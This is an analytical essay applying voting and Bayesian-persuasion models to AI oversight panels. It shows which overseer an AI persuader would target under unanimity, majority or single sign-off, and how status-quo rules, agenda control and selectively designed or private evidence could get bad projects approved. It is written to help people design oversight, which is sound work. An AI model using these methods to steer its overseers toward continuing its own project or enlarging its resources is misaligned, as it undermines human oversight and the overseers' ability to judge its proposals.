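# Which overseer an AI persuader would target under unanimity, majority and single sign-off

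## Approval rules, the status quo and the member whose vote decides

Organisations that use AI systems often assign people to approve what a system proposes or to stop it. When several people share that job, the number of votes required and what happens if the votes fall short determine whose support a party most needs to get the outcome it wants. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem for decades, mostly with legislatures, juries and company boards in mind. Their basic answer is that persuasion is most useful when it reaches the hardest member to satisfy under unanimity, the middle member under majority rule, and the most lenient member where one signature is enough. That answer depends on assumptions that fairly ordinary changes to a procedure can make false.

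Suppose an AI research system has spent two months on one approach to a problem, and its human team wants to redirect it to another. The system submits a proposal to continue, with its results so far and a case for why the next month would be worthwhile. The five people who decide all read the same file and are equally confident that continuing is a good idea. They still disagree about how to vote, because some would approve the proposal at even odds and others want to be nearly certain.

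The persuader is the party, human or AI, that wants the group to reach a particular decision, and here it is the AI system. The decision rule is the number or combination of votes needed to change the status quo, which is whatever happens if the group does not reach those votes. The status quo is easy to get wrong in this case because "continue" sounds like leaving things as they are. If the system's computing budget runs out on Friday unless the five renew it, the status quo is that the work ends. If the jobs keep running until someone cancels them, the status quo is that the work goes on, and the five are voting on whether to stop it.

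Each member also has an approval threshold, which is how confident that member must be that the proposal is good before voting for it. The threshold depends on how the member weighs wrongly approving against wrongly refusing. If *q* is the probability that continuing is good, *g* is the gain if it is, and *l* is the loss if it is not, then approving is at least as good as refusing when *qg* ≥ (1 − *q*)*l*. The threshold for *q* is therefore *l*/(*g* + *l*). Suppose the five members' thresholds are 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9. The member at 0.9 need not be stubborn, nor the member at 0.4 gullible, because the first thinks the loss from a wrong approval is nine times the gain from a right one, while the second thinks it is only two thirds of the gain.

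### The k-th most lenient member

The *n* members can be ranked from most lenient (lowest threshold) to strictest. If the rule requires *k* approvals and the members share one belief, the proposal passes exactly when that belief reaches the *k*-th member's threshold. At that level, the *k*-th member and everyone more lenient vote yes, which gives the required *k* votes. If the belief is any lower, at most *k* − 1 members vote yes.

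With *k* = 1 the rule is single sign-off. Any one eligible member can approve, so the requirement is the most lenient member's 0.4. A majority of five is three votes, so the median member (the one in the middle of the ranking) sets the requirement at 0.6. With *k* = *n* the rule is unanimity. Every member is then a veto holder, meaning that the status quo cannot change without that member's consent. The veto holder who is hardest to satisfy is the holdout, who sets the requirement at 0.9. The idea of a veto holder comes from political science, where *Decision Making in Political Systems* (2009) defines a "veto player" in nearly the same words and uses the idea to compare how easily different systems of government can change policy.

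In *Persuading Voters*, Alonso and Câmara (2016) model a politician who wants a group to adopt a proposal over a default policy and who chooses what test to run on it, with everyone seeing the result. They show that if all voters agree on which circumstances make the proposal better or worse, the politician can treat the group as one representative voter, who becomes harder to persuade as *k* rises. When the proposal is simply good or bad, as in the five-member example, the representative voter is the *k*-th member. When members disagree about what would make the proposal good, there may be no single ranking of members, and the politician can win different majorities with different findings.

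The rule holds even if the persuader does not know who the *k*-th member is. In a model in *The comparative statics of persuasion* (2022), the sender of the evidence knows only the distribution from which the members' thresholds are independently drawn. The chance of approval at a given shared belief is then the chance that the *k*-th lowest of *n* thresholds lies below it. If that distribution is uniform between 0 and 1, the *k*-th lowest threshold is on average *k*/(*n* + 1). For five members, this is about 0.17 under single sign-off, 0.5 under majority and 0.83 under unanimity. For twenty-one members, the figures are about 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95. Adding eligible reviewers to a single sign-off rule therefore makes it laxer, which is probably not what most people who add reviewers intend.

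This analysis assumes that the proposal is fixed. A persuader who can change it may win over a strict member by offering a concession instead of evidence.

### When the project is already running

Now suppose the jobs keep running unless *m* of the five members vote to stop them. The persuader then needs *n* − *m* + 1 satisfied members, so the binding threshold is that of the (*n* − *m* + 1)-th most lenient member, who is also the *m*-th strictest. If any one member can stop the project, all five must be satisfied and the 0.9 member's threshold binds. If stopping it takes all five votes, the persuader needs to satisfy only one member, and a shared belief of 0.4 is enough.

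| Votes the rule requires | Shared belief that lets the project go on, if the votes are needed to approve it | Shared belief that lets the project go on, if the votes are needed to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The second column reverses the first. An outsider therefore can't judge how careful a panel is from "We require unanimity" without knowing whether the panel must be unanimous to approve or to stop. The decisive member is the same in both columns only under simple majority, and only when the group has an odd number of members. In a group of six, the fourth most lenient member is decisive if approval takes four votes, and the third most lenient is decisive if stopping takes four.

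A veto, as defined above, protects the status quo. Where any one member can stop the project, each can overturn the status quo alone, so none of them has a veto in this sense, although people naturally say that they all do. Where stopping takes all five, every member has a veto, and these vetoes help the persuader.

The table also assumes that people apply the same threshold to both questions, but they may not. Someone who would want 0.75 before approving new work might let existing work continue at 0.6, because interrupting it has downsides of its own. The numbers in the right-hand column would then be lower than shown.

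International trade law made this reversal deliberately. Under the old GATT system, the predecessor of the World Trade Organization, governments adopted a ruling in a trade dispute only by consensus, so the losing country could block it alone. The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994) reversed the default. Under Article 16(4), the member governments, sitting as the Dispute Settlement Body, adopt a panel's report within 60 days unless a party appeals or the body "decides by consensus not to adopt the report". A country that wants to block a ruling now has to persuade every other member, including the one that won the case. The rule still depends on consensus, but the deciding government is now the one most satisfied with the ruling, usually the winner, rather than the one least satisfied with it.

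### Lenient, movable and pivotal

So far, the decisive member has been defined by their place in a ranking. "Pivotal" means something slightly different, and confusing it with being lenient or easy to persuade leads to wrong guesses about which member a persuader will try to influence.

A member is pivotal if their vote, given the others' votes, decides the outcome. Kurz and Napel (2018), in *The roll call interpretation of the Shapley value*, describe members voting one after another, where the pivotal member is the first whose vote settles the outcome whatever the later voters do. They stress that a "no" can be pivotal as well as a "yes", since it can put the required number of approvals out of reach. When *k* of *n* members must approve, this happens at the (*n* − *k* + 1)th refusal.

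Which members are pivotal depends on their shared belief. Under majority rule, a belief of 0.55 produces two yes votes, and each of the other three members is pivotal because any of them could supply the missing vote. At 0.65 there are three yes votes, and each of those three members is pivotal because losing any one of them would defeat the proposal. Nobody is pivotal at 0.45, when only one member approves, or at 0.8, when four do. The 0.6 member, who is the median, is the only one who is pivotal both when the proposal is one vote short and when it has just enough votes. With shared evidence, the median member's vote is also the first to change in either case.

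The best-known measure of voting power, which Shapley and Shubik introduced in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954), is designed to judge a set of rules before anyone knows what the members will want. It gives each voter's chance of being pivotal when the voters are put in a random order. Five members with one vote each therefore have a fifth of the power, whatever *k* is. Reversing the status quo doesn't change the index either, because, as Kurz and Napel note, it is the same for the power to pass a measure and the power to block it. In the five-member example, however, that reversal moves the binding threshold from 0.4 to 0.9.

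Kurz and Napel prove that the index equals a member's actual chance of being pivotal in such a roll call, across all voting games, only if votes are exchangeable, meaning that the probability of a voting pattern depends on how many members say yes and not on who they are. The mismatch arises because a known ranking by leniency severely violates this condition. The 0.9 member never says yes unless the 0.4 member does too. The index is therefore poorly suited to guessing whom a persuader with some knowledge of the members would approach, though it is a reasonable tool for judging whether a constitution is fair.

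A lenient member has a low threshold for approval, but may not be movable, meaning that their belief shifts a lot in response to a given argument. A member who already agrees needs no persuading. In Alonso and Câmara's model, a politician facing a single decision-maker who is already willing to approve runs no test, or a completely uninformative one, because information could only make approval less likely. Similarly, under single sign-off with a shared belief of 0.55, the member with a threshold of 0.4 would already sign, so effort spent persuading that member is wasted.

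Under the stricter rules, the persuader still has to raise belief that the project is good, and the strength of evidence needed rises faster than the members' thresholds. Evidence multiplies the odds, and a belief of 0.55 is odds of about 1.2 to 1. To persuade the 0.6 member, the persuader needs evidence about 1.2 times as likely to appear if the project is good as if it is bad. The ratio is about 2.5 for the 0.75 member and about 7.4 for the 0.9 member. These ratios don't establish whether such evidence exists or how often an honest test would produce it.

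If members read the same evidence differently, or see different evidence, their thresholds no longer predict the order in which they will agree. Suppose members again start at 0.55 under majority rule, and a demonstration takes the member with the 0.75 threshold to 0.8, while the member with the 0.6 threshold distrusts demonstrations and ends up at 0.57. The proposal passes with the votes of the 0.4, 0.5 and 0.75 members, without the median member's agreement. Majority rule allows this substitution because any three votes are enough. Unanimity does not, since it requires every vote, but the holdout is now the member furthest from being satisfied, who may not have the highest threshold.

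### One signature from anyone, or from a named person

A procedure that requires one signature can be the loosest in the table or one of the strictest, depending on who may sign. Under single sign-off, any eligible member can approve, so the persuader needs to convince only the most lenient one. With a designated approver, the rule requires the approval of one named person, so the persuader cannot choose its target. If that person is the 0.9 member, the bar is the same as under unanimity. If the organisation picks the approver by lot from the five members, the bar averages 0.63. The completed form shows one name in every case, so an auditor has to find out who else could have signed it.

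Software teams choose between these rules in a settings menu. On code-hosting platforms, a "code owner" is a person or team responsible for particular files, and GitHub's *About code owners* explains that administrators can require a code owner's approval before an author merges a change. GitCode's *Code Owners Review Settings* describes a setting called "collaboration approval mode" for rules that list several owners. When it is on, any one owner's approval is enough, and when it is off, all of them must approve. If the five members above were the owners, turning the setting on would lower the bar from 0.9 to 0.4.

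Requiring signatures from separate groups gives something in between. Google Cloud's *Manage pull request approvals with CODEOWNERS* describes sections that act as independent requirements, such as security and quality assurance, each needing one approval unless the team sets another number. If the 0.75 and 0.9 members are in security and the other three are in quality assurance, the change needs the most lenient person in each group, and the stricter of those two sets the threshold at 0.75. Requiring any two signatures from the same five people without groups would set it at only 0.5. Shapley and Shubik noticed a related effect: where every component of a system must approve, making one component easier to block raises its share of the total power.

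Members' votes may also carry unequal weight, in which case finding the pivotal member means adding up votes rather than counting members. *The Shapley–Shubik Model*, a textbook treatment, uses the example of a bill to set a petrol tax. It orders the voters by their view of the tax and adds up their votes in that order, and the pivotal voter is the one who brings the total to the quota. The same method works for the Council of the European Union, where the governments of the member states vote. According to the Council's *Voting system*, about 80% of its legislative work needs a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 states, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The pivotal government is therefore the fifteenth most favourable, or a later one if the large countries are the most reluctant.

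On matters that member states consider sensitive, the Council decides by unanimity. Each state has a veto, but an abstention does not block a decision. A persuader therefore only has to keep the holdout from voting no, and a government may need much less confidence to abstain than to vote yes.

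## Spatial models: how the status quo selects the binding veto holder

Many decisions are about how much rather than whether, and whoever writes the proposal can ask for less. Suppose the five people who oversee the AI research system must decide what share of the team's computing budget it gets next month. Their preferred shares are 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and the system wants 0.9. They agree on the facts but want different amounts. Political scientists call each member's favourite option an ideal point, and they call models of this kind spatial because the options lie on a line and each member prefers whichever option is nearer to their ideal point.

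### When any option can come to a vote

The economist Duncan Black proved the basic result in 1948. In the setting he studied, which Vlek describes in *Duncan Black*, a committee compares every motion with every other and adopts the one, if there is one, that beats each of the rest by a simple majority. Black showed that the winner is the median member's ideal point if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each member has a favourite option and likes others less the further they are from it in either direction. For example, if five members have ideal points at 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the first three prefer 0.5 to anything higher and the last three prefer it to anything lower, so 0.5 gets at least three votes against any alternative.

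A persuader facing this procedure can gain only by moving the median ideal point. But the procedure assumes that someone will propose 0.5. In a passage quoted in the forum post *Original median voter theorem paper, Duncan Black in 1948*, Black set aside the question of where motions come from. If the AI system drafts the only proposal, 0.5 may never come to a vote.

### When one party writes the proposal

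Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied an agenda setter, a party that alone can put a proposal to the vote. Voters can only accept or reject the proposal, and if they reject it, the status quo remains. Romer and Rosenthal had in mind a setter like a school superintendent, who wants the largest budget that voters will pass and knows what they will accept.

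What a member will accept depends on the status quo. If the status quo is *q*, below the member's ideal point *x*, the member will accept any increase up to 2*x* − *q*, which is as far above *x* as *q* is below it. With a status quo of 0.2, the five members' ceilings are 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. A proposal that needs all five votes can't exceed 0.4, and one that needs three can't exceed 0.8. Under single sign-off, the member at 0.7 would accept up to 1.2, so the system can reach its target of 0.9.

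| Status quo | Proposer wants | Result under unanimity | Result under majority | Result under single sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 (member at 0.3 binds) | 0.8 (member at 0.5 binds) | 0.9 |
| 0.35 | 0.9 | No increase (member at 0.3 blocks) | 0.65 (member at 0.5 binds) | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 (member at 0.7 binds) | 0.2 (member at 0.5 binds) | 0.1 |

In the second row, the member at 0.3 already thinks 0.35 is too much and refuses any increase. In the third, the project has 0.8 of the budget and the proposer is a finance officer who wants to cut it to 0.1. The holdout is now the member at 0.7, who most favoured an increase when the system was arguing for one. So to identify its holdout, an organisation has to know the members' views, where the status quo is and which way the proposal would move it.

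The median member decides the majority votes in the table but gains little from them. In the first row, the outcome moves from 0.2 to 0.8, which is just as far from that member's ideal point of 0.5. All five members would prefer 0.7 to 0.8, but none can propose it. Romer and Rosenthal found the same thing in an example about replacing a bridge. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters approve more spending than any of them wants.

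Letting someone else make a proposal changes this considerably. If the median member could put 0.5 up against the system's 0.8, four of the five members would prefer 0.5. Krehbiel and Wiseman (2012) model a two-party legislature in *Minority Party Influence in Competitive Partisan Legislatures* and find that giving the minority leader the right to offer a single amendment makes the outcome significantly more moderate.

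### A worse status quo helps the proposer

Romer and Rosenthal's main result is that lowering a status quo that is already below the median ideal point never lowers the approved budget and usually raises it. They proposed testing this on Oregon's school districts. Without a vote, a district could levy an amount based on its 1916 spending and increased by 6% a year. Districts that spent little in 1916 had a status quo near zero, so the model predicts that they would have larger budgets than otherwise similar districts.

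The same reasoning made Romer and Rosenthal doubt zero-base budgeting, under which an agency has to justify its whole budget from zero. A bill then before the US Congress would have imposed such reviews every five years. They argued that the bill could strengthen agencies whose work most legislators wanted to keep, because the alternative to the agency's figure would be no programme at all.

Letting an AI project's budget lapse unless people renew it can therefore help the system get a larger budget, even though the rule seems cautious. If the status quo in the example drops from 0.2 to zero, the ceilings rise to 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. The system can then get 0.6 under unanimity instead of 0.4, and its full 0.9 under majority instead of 0.8. The lapse rule still protects the members from a project they all want to end. But when they all want some of the project and the system alone writes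 the proposal, a small guaranteed budget would make it easier for them to refuse a large one.

### Adjusting the proposal instead of the member's mind

In this model, a proposer who controls the content of the proposal doesn't have to persuade anyone. Under unanimity, with a status quo of 0.2, the system proposes 0.4, and the member at 0.3 votes yes without changing any belief or preference. An auditor who looked for influence by asking who had changed their mind would not detect it.

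Persuasion can still reduce how much the proposer has to concede. To get unanimous approval for 0.6, the system would have to move the most reluctant member's ideal point from 0.3 to 0.4. Each 0.01 of movement would allow the proposal to rise by 0.02, up to 0.6. At that point, the member who started at 0.4 would also limit the proposal, so going further would require persuading both members.

Beliefs about the status quo affect every member's ceiling. If the members come to think that a no vote would leave the project with 0.1 rather than 0.2, all five ceilings rise by 0.1, and the system gets its 0.9 under majority rule. The members therefore have good reason to ask someone other than the proposer what happens after a refusal.

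Krehbiel and Wiseman add side payments, such as favours on unrelated bills. When the status quo is far from the centre, the majority leader in their model needs none, because a well-chosen bill is enough. When the status quo is near the centre, the leader proposes a bill that goes further than the median member would accept, and compensates several members, from the median to the one closest to accepting the bill without compensation. The persuader then has several targets under majority rule.

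This analysis assumes that the proposer can judge the ceilings accurately. A proposer who asks for 0.8 when the median member will accept only 0.78 is left with the status quo of 0.2. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, acknowledges that the model imposes "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process".

Distance may also be a poor guide to what members will accept. Suppose the median member minds an overshoot four times as much as an equal shortfall. With a status quo of 0.2, that member accepts nothing above 0.575, while the member at 0.4 still accepts 0.6. A proposal of 0.6 passes with the votes of the members at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, so the member at 0.4 now binds. In Romer and Rosenthal's bridge example, which has only three voters, the decisive voter changes four times as the old bridge improves. They conclude that the emphasis on the median voter is misleading when one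 party controls the agenda.

### The gridlock interval

Under unanimity, no proposal can change a status quo between 0.3 and 0.7, because the member at 0.3 refuses every increase from 0.3 or above and the member at 0.7 refuses every cut from 0.7 or below. This range is called the gridlock interval. It narrows to 0.4 to 0.6 if the rule requires four votes of five, and to 0.5 alone under simple majority. Single sign-off has no gridlock interval. From 0.5, the member at 0.7 would sign an increase to 0.9 and the member at 0.3 would sign a cut to 0.1, so rival proposers could keep reversing each other's changes.

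The term comes from Keith Krehbiel's theory of lawmaking in the US Congress. His *Pivotal Politics* argues that the vote that matters is usually the one that ends a filibuster (an attempt to block a bill by prolonging debate) or overrides a president's veto, rather than the one that completes a simple majority. Magazinnik's *Introduction to the American Political Process* gives the order of moves: the median legislator proposes a bill, three fifths must agree to end debate, the president signs or vetoes, and two thirds can override a veto.

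In a simple example, a single chamber has 100 members, numbered from left to right, and the president is to the left of most of them. A bill that moves policy left has the president's support but needs 60 votes, so member 60 has to accept it. A bill that moves policy right faces a veto and needs 67 votes, so member 34 has to accept it. Policies between those two members' ideal points stay where they are. The members whose consent matters most are therefore well away from the median, and the direction of the bill determines which one matters. Tests of whether a wider gap between these two ideal points produces fewer laws have had mixed results, although *Pivotal Politics and the ideological content of Landmark Laws* (2017) reports support for the prediction among laws that involve ideology.

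### Veto holders who make no difference

*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) uses the term winset for the set of options that could replace the status quo. When every member has a veto, the winset contains only the options that all of them would accept. With a status quo of 0.2, the member at 0.3 accepts anything from 0.2 to 0.4. The other four accept that whole range and more, so the winset runs from 0.2 to 0.4 and their vetoes do not narrow it.

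Tsebelis generalises this into an absorption rule: a veto holder whose ideal point lies between those of other veto holders doesn't affect which changes are possible. Removing the members at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 would leave every unanimity result in the table as it is. So would adding ten more members between 0.3 and 0.7. A new member at 0.25 would make a difference: with a status quo of 0.2, the highest share that everyone would accept falls from 0.4 to 0.3. An organisation that adds approvers to make a proposer's task harder should therefore check whether their views fall outside the range it already has. (New approvers might still notice errors that the others missed, but in this model there are no errors to notice.)

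Two people with equal vetoes can also have unequal influence if only one of them writes the proposal. If members at 0.3 and 0.7 must both agree and the status quo is 0.2, the result is 0.4 when the member at 0.7 writes the proposal and 0.3 when the member at 0.3 does. Tsebelis argues that, for this reason, the US Congress, which writes the bills, has more say over legislation than the president, who can only sign or veto them.

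### When nobody knows the members' preferences

These predictions require knowing the positions of the members and the status quo. Someone writing the rules of a new committee usually doesn't know them, but can still calculate the Shapley–Shubik index, which is each member's chance of being pivotal when members join in support of a proposal in random order. Five equal members score 0.2 each, and giving one of them a veto changes the scores.

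Suppose approval takes three of five votes, including the safety lead's. If the safety lead joins first or second, the proposal still has too few votes to pass. If the safety lead joins third, fourth or fifth, only that vote is missing. The safety lead is therefore pivotal in three of the five positions and scores 0.6. The other four voters share the remaining 0.4, or 0.1 each. If the rule required only one vote besides the safety lead's, the safety lead would score 0.8 and the others 0.05 each.

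The same veto can matter a great deal or not at all on a particular proposal. In an example where the status quo is 0.2 and the system wants 0.9, the safety lead's score is 0.6 whether they are the member at 0.3 or the member at 0.7. If they are at 0.3, the system can get only 0.4, and the safety lead is the person to win over. If they are at 0.7, the median member binds, and the system gets 0.8, as it would without the veto.

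### More than one issue

A single proposal might set the project's budget, its access to data and how often people check its work. Members who agree about one of these may disagree about another, and there may be no median member. *Decision Making in Political Systems* gives the example of three legislators choosing a defence budget and a social security budget. Unless their ideal points lie on a straight line, for any status quo, some majority prefers an alternative. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, show that under certain conditions requiring a 64% majority restores a stable outcome, at the average voter's ideal point instead of the median's.

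A proposer can exploit the missing median. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, give an example with four policies, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, which the agenda setter likes in that order. The three voters rank them as follows:

- Voter 1: *z*, *w*, *x*, *y*
- Voter 2: *x*, *y*, *z*, *w*
- Voter 3: *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*

The status quo is *z*. Two of the three voters prefer *y* to *z*, two prefer *x* to *y*, and two prefer *w* to *x*. The setter proposes *y*, then *x*, then *w*, and ends up with *w*, even though all three voters prefer *z* to *w*.

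Ali and colleagues show that voters who foresee this will still accept the first step if there are three rounds and the setter can choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote. Rejecting *y* in the first round would leave the setter two rounds, which is enough to reach *x*, and voters 1 and 3 like *x* even less than *w*.

More generally, they prove that with enough rounds the setter gets its favourite policy under majority rule in almost any spatial problem with three or more dimensions. If the setter can also offer transfers, the result holds for every voting rule that gives nobody a veto, and under majority rule three rounds are enough. These results depend on there being a last round, since in other models unlimited reconsideration severely constrains the setter.

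A veto holder can refuse every proposal and keep the original status quo, so the proposer can't leave that person worse off. The prediction that a persuader must satisfy the holdout under unanimity therefore holds up much better with several issues than the prediction about the median under majority rule. Who the holdout is still depends on which combination of changes the proposer wants.

### Vetoes that the written rule does not show

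The formal rule may also fail to show who holds a veto. European treaties allowed governments to decide some matters by qualified majority long before 1987, but under an agreement called the Luxembourg compromise, governments still required unanimity in practice. Someone who read only the treaties would have expected a proposer to need the support of far fewer governments than it did.

Absences can also create vetoes. Tsebelis notes that when a rule requires a majority of all members and a third of them are away, a proposal needs three quarters of those present. If two of the five overseers are away and the rule still requires three votes, each of the other three has a veto. With a status quo of 0.2, the system can still get 0.8 if the members at 0.3 and 0.4 are away, but only 0.4 if those at 0.6 and 0.7 are. A member who rejects every proposal on principle has the same effect as an absent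 one.

A formal veto can also be avoidable. When François Mitterrand was president of France and his opponents controlled parliament, he refused to sign their government's ordinances, which needed his signature. The majority then passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto.

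## Information models: whom a persuader must convince

The five people deciding whether the AI research system should continue don't know whether continuing is a good idea, whereas the members in a spatial model know what each proposal would do and disagree about how much of it they want. Economists study decisions under this kind of uncertainty with models of Bayesian persuasion. The persuader chooses what evidence the members will get but can't falsify the result, and the members update their beliefs correctly.

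*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates the idea with a prosecutor and a judge. The judge starts with a belief of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty. Convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent matter equally to the judge, so a belief of 0.5 is enough to convict. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor does better with one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Incriminating evidence then turns up in 60% of cases, and half of those defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all, even knowing exactly how the investigation works.

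### The best approval rate

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let *p* be the members' shared belief before they see any evidence, and *t* the threshold of the member whose vote decides. Averaged over everything the evidence might show, the later belief must equal *p*, because someone who expected to become more confident on average should be more confident already. If the proposal passes with probability *A*, belief is at least *t* in those cases and at least zero in the others, so *At* ≤ *p*. The best approval rate is therefore

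*A* = min(1, *p*/*t*).

A test reaches this limit if it is always favourable when the project is good, and is favourable with probability *p*(1 − *t*)/(*t*(1 − *p*)) when the project is bad.

Suppose the five members have thresholds of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9, and share an initial belief of 0.3 that a project is good. The highest approval rate the persuader can achieve is 75% under single sign-off, 50% under majority rule and about 33% under unanimity. Good projects are 30% of proposals and always pass, so the remaining approvals are mistakes. Bad projects that pass make up 45% of all proposals under single sign-off and about 3% under unanimity.

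Lowering the holdout's threshold by 0.1 would raise the approval rate under unanimity from 0.33 to 0.375. Lowering the median member's threshold by the same amount would raise the rate under majority rule from 0.5 to 0.6, and lowering the most lenient member's would raise the rate under single sign-off from 0.75 to 1. Under each rule, lowering any other member's threshold by 0.1 would not change the approval rate. The basic claim about whom a persuader would target therefore holds exactly in this setting.

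### Shared evidence and shared interests

The calculation assumes public persuasion, in which every member gets the same evidence, and a project that is either good for all of them or bad for all of them. Chan, Li and Wang (2015), in *Discriminatory Persuasion*, confirm that under these conditions a persuader who needs *k* votes should aim at the *k*-th easiest voter to convince. Voters who are easier to convince than that one end up more confident than they need to be.

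*Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent* (Bardhi and Guo, 2018) shows that, under unanimity, the persuader does exactly as well as if the strictest member were deciding alone. That member gains nothing from the evidence, since a favourable result leaves them indifferent between approving and refusing. The more lenient members do gain, because convincing the strictest member takes a better test than they would have demanded.

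Bardhi and Guo also find that, under unanimity, it makes no difference whether the members see one another's evidence or in what order the persuader approaches them. A member's yes matters only if everyone else says yes too, so each member votes as if the others had already approved. Adding another member never helps the persuader in their model. (It can help when investigating is costly, because some members may then rely on a colleague's work.)

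### Findings that win different majorities

Public evidence stops favouring the median member once members disagree about what would make the project good. Alonso and Câmara give an example with three voters, A, B and C, and three equally likely states, *a*, *b* and *c*. In state *a*, the proposal is worth 1.1 to A and −1 to each of the others. State *b* favours B in the same way, and state *c* favours C.

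Without evidence, each voter expects to lose 0.3 from the proposal and votes no. If everyone learned the exact state, two of the three would vote no. But the politician can run a test that rules out one state without showing which of the other two is true. If it rules out *c*, A and B each have an even chance of gaining 1.1 or losing 1, so they expect to gain 0.05 and vote yes. If it rules out *b*, A and C vote yes, and if it rules out *a*, B and C do. The proposal therefore always passes under majority rule, although each voter loses 0.3 on average.

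No single voter decides the outcome here, so the politician has no fixed target. Under unanimity the proposal would never pass, because the three voters' payoffs add up to −0.9 in every state and no evidence could make all three willing to approve it at once.

Something similar can happen among members who agree much more closely. Suppose a project may be sound, have a minor flaw or have a major flaw. Three reviewers all want to approve sound projects and refuse flawed ones, and all think that a major flaw is worse:

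| Reviewer | Sound (probability 0.3) | Minor flaw (0.1) | Major flaw (0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | +1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Safety lead | +1 | −1 | −9 |
| Lawyer | +1 | −3 | −4 |

Under majority rule, a test with only one favourable result can achieve an approval rate of at most 0.42, while a test with two can reach 0.45. The first favourable result comes up for a third of the sound projects and all those with a minor flaw, and the engineer and the safety lead approve. The second comes up for the remaining sound projects and one in twelve of those with a major flaw, and the engineer and the lawyer approve. If the reviewers learned only that one of the two had come up, and not which, the safety lead and the lawyer would both refuse.

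Alonso and Câmara prove that whenever a persuader does best by winning different majorities like this, a majority of the voters are worse off than if they had seen no evidence. Their earlier result about a representative voter still holds, but that voter may not be anyone on the panel. In this example, the test result determines whether the safety lead or the lawyer has the decisive vote.

### Separate messages

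In private persuasion, the persuader gives different members different evidence. Under any rule short of unanimity, this can help the persuader even if the project is either good for everyone or bad for everyone.

We assume for now that the same five members each vote on what their own evidence leads them to believe. The persuader can then mislead each of them only so often. The member at 0.5 can see encouraging evidence about a bad project in at most 30% of all cases, because the 30% in which the project is good must make up at least half of the cases where that member sees encouraging evidence. The limits are 45% for the member at 0.4, 20% at 0.6, 10% at 0.75 and about 3% at 0.9.

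Shared evidence leaves much of the members' tolerance for error unused. Under majority rule, bad projects can pass in only 20% of cases, the median member's limit, even though the two more lenient members would tolerate more errors. With separate messages, the persuader can get different trios to approve different bad projects. The member at 0.4 is in every trio. The other four members' limits add up to about 63%, and each bad project needs approval from two of those members, so bad projects can pass in nearly 32% of cases. Adding the good projects gives an approval rate of 0.62.

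| Votes required | Best approval rate, same evidence for all | Best approval rate, separate coordinated messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.84 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.4 | 0.43 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The median member votes for only about 63% of the bad projects that pass under majority rule. In the other cases, the persuader convinces a stricter member instead. The persuader can't do this under unanimity, because all five members must approve.

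To gain from sending members private messages, the persuader has to coordinate them. Wang (2015), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Receivers*, finds that private persuasion leaves the persuader no better off than public persuasion, and sometimes worse off. Chan and colleagues point out that Wang's private messages are independent of one another, so the persuader can't choose which members will be wrong together.

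### What members infer from having the deciding vote

In the table, members are assumed not to consider when their votes matter. If they did, the scheme behind the last column would fail. Under majority rule, a good project gets five yes votes, so no single vote changes the outcome, but a bad project gets exactly three, so each of them is pivotal. A member who realized that their vote matters only if the project is bad would vote no, whatever their own evidence suggested.

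*Persuading Strategic Voters* studies schemes in which voters who act on their own beliefs have no reason to change their votes after considering when those votes would be decisive. Without unanimity, no single vote can change the outcome under the best such scheme. In the five-member example, the persuader would therefore have to win four votes instead of three for a bad project. That would lower the approval rate to 0.43, so the persuader would do better with shared evidence.

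Bardhi and Guo let the persuader exploit this reasoning instead, and find that private messages can then make approval almost certain under any rule short of unanimity. In their example, either of two members can approve the project alone, and the persuader privately recommends a vote to each. The project may be good for both members, for one or for neither. The persuader nearly always recommends approval to both. If the project is good for both, there is, say, a 1% chance that only the first member gets this recommendation. Otherwise, the chance is 0.01%.

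The first member's yes matters only if the second votes no. A member who is advised to approve can therefore reason that if their vote matters, the project is probably good for both. They vote yes even though the recommendation has taught them almost nothing about the project. The second member reasons the same way. The persuader is most likely to recommend that both refuse when the project is bad for both, so the members follow that recommendation too. The project passes at least 99% of the time, and the persuader could bring this as close to 100% as it liked by using smaller probabilities.

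The same method would work on the five members under majority rule. The persuader would almost always recommend approval to at least four of them, and rarely to exactly three. The member with the 0.9 threshold would follow the recommendation if the three-member case were at least 21 times as likely for a good project as for a bad one. The persuader would not need to win over any particular member, and the thresholds would hardly matter. Unanimity rules this out because the persuader needs every vote.

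A real panel probably wouldn't behave this way. The member at 0.9 would be approving a project they gave only about a 30% chance of being good, because of what would be true in a situation that almost never arises. The result is better read as a warning that majority rule guarantees nothing when one party controls everything each member sees. The result also requires that the persuader can base each recommendation on everything it knows. Bardhi and Guo show that approval is never certain if each member's evidence can concern only the aspect of the project that matters to that member.

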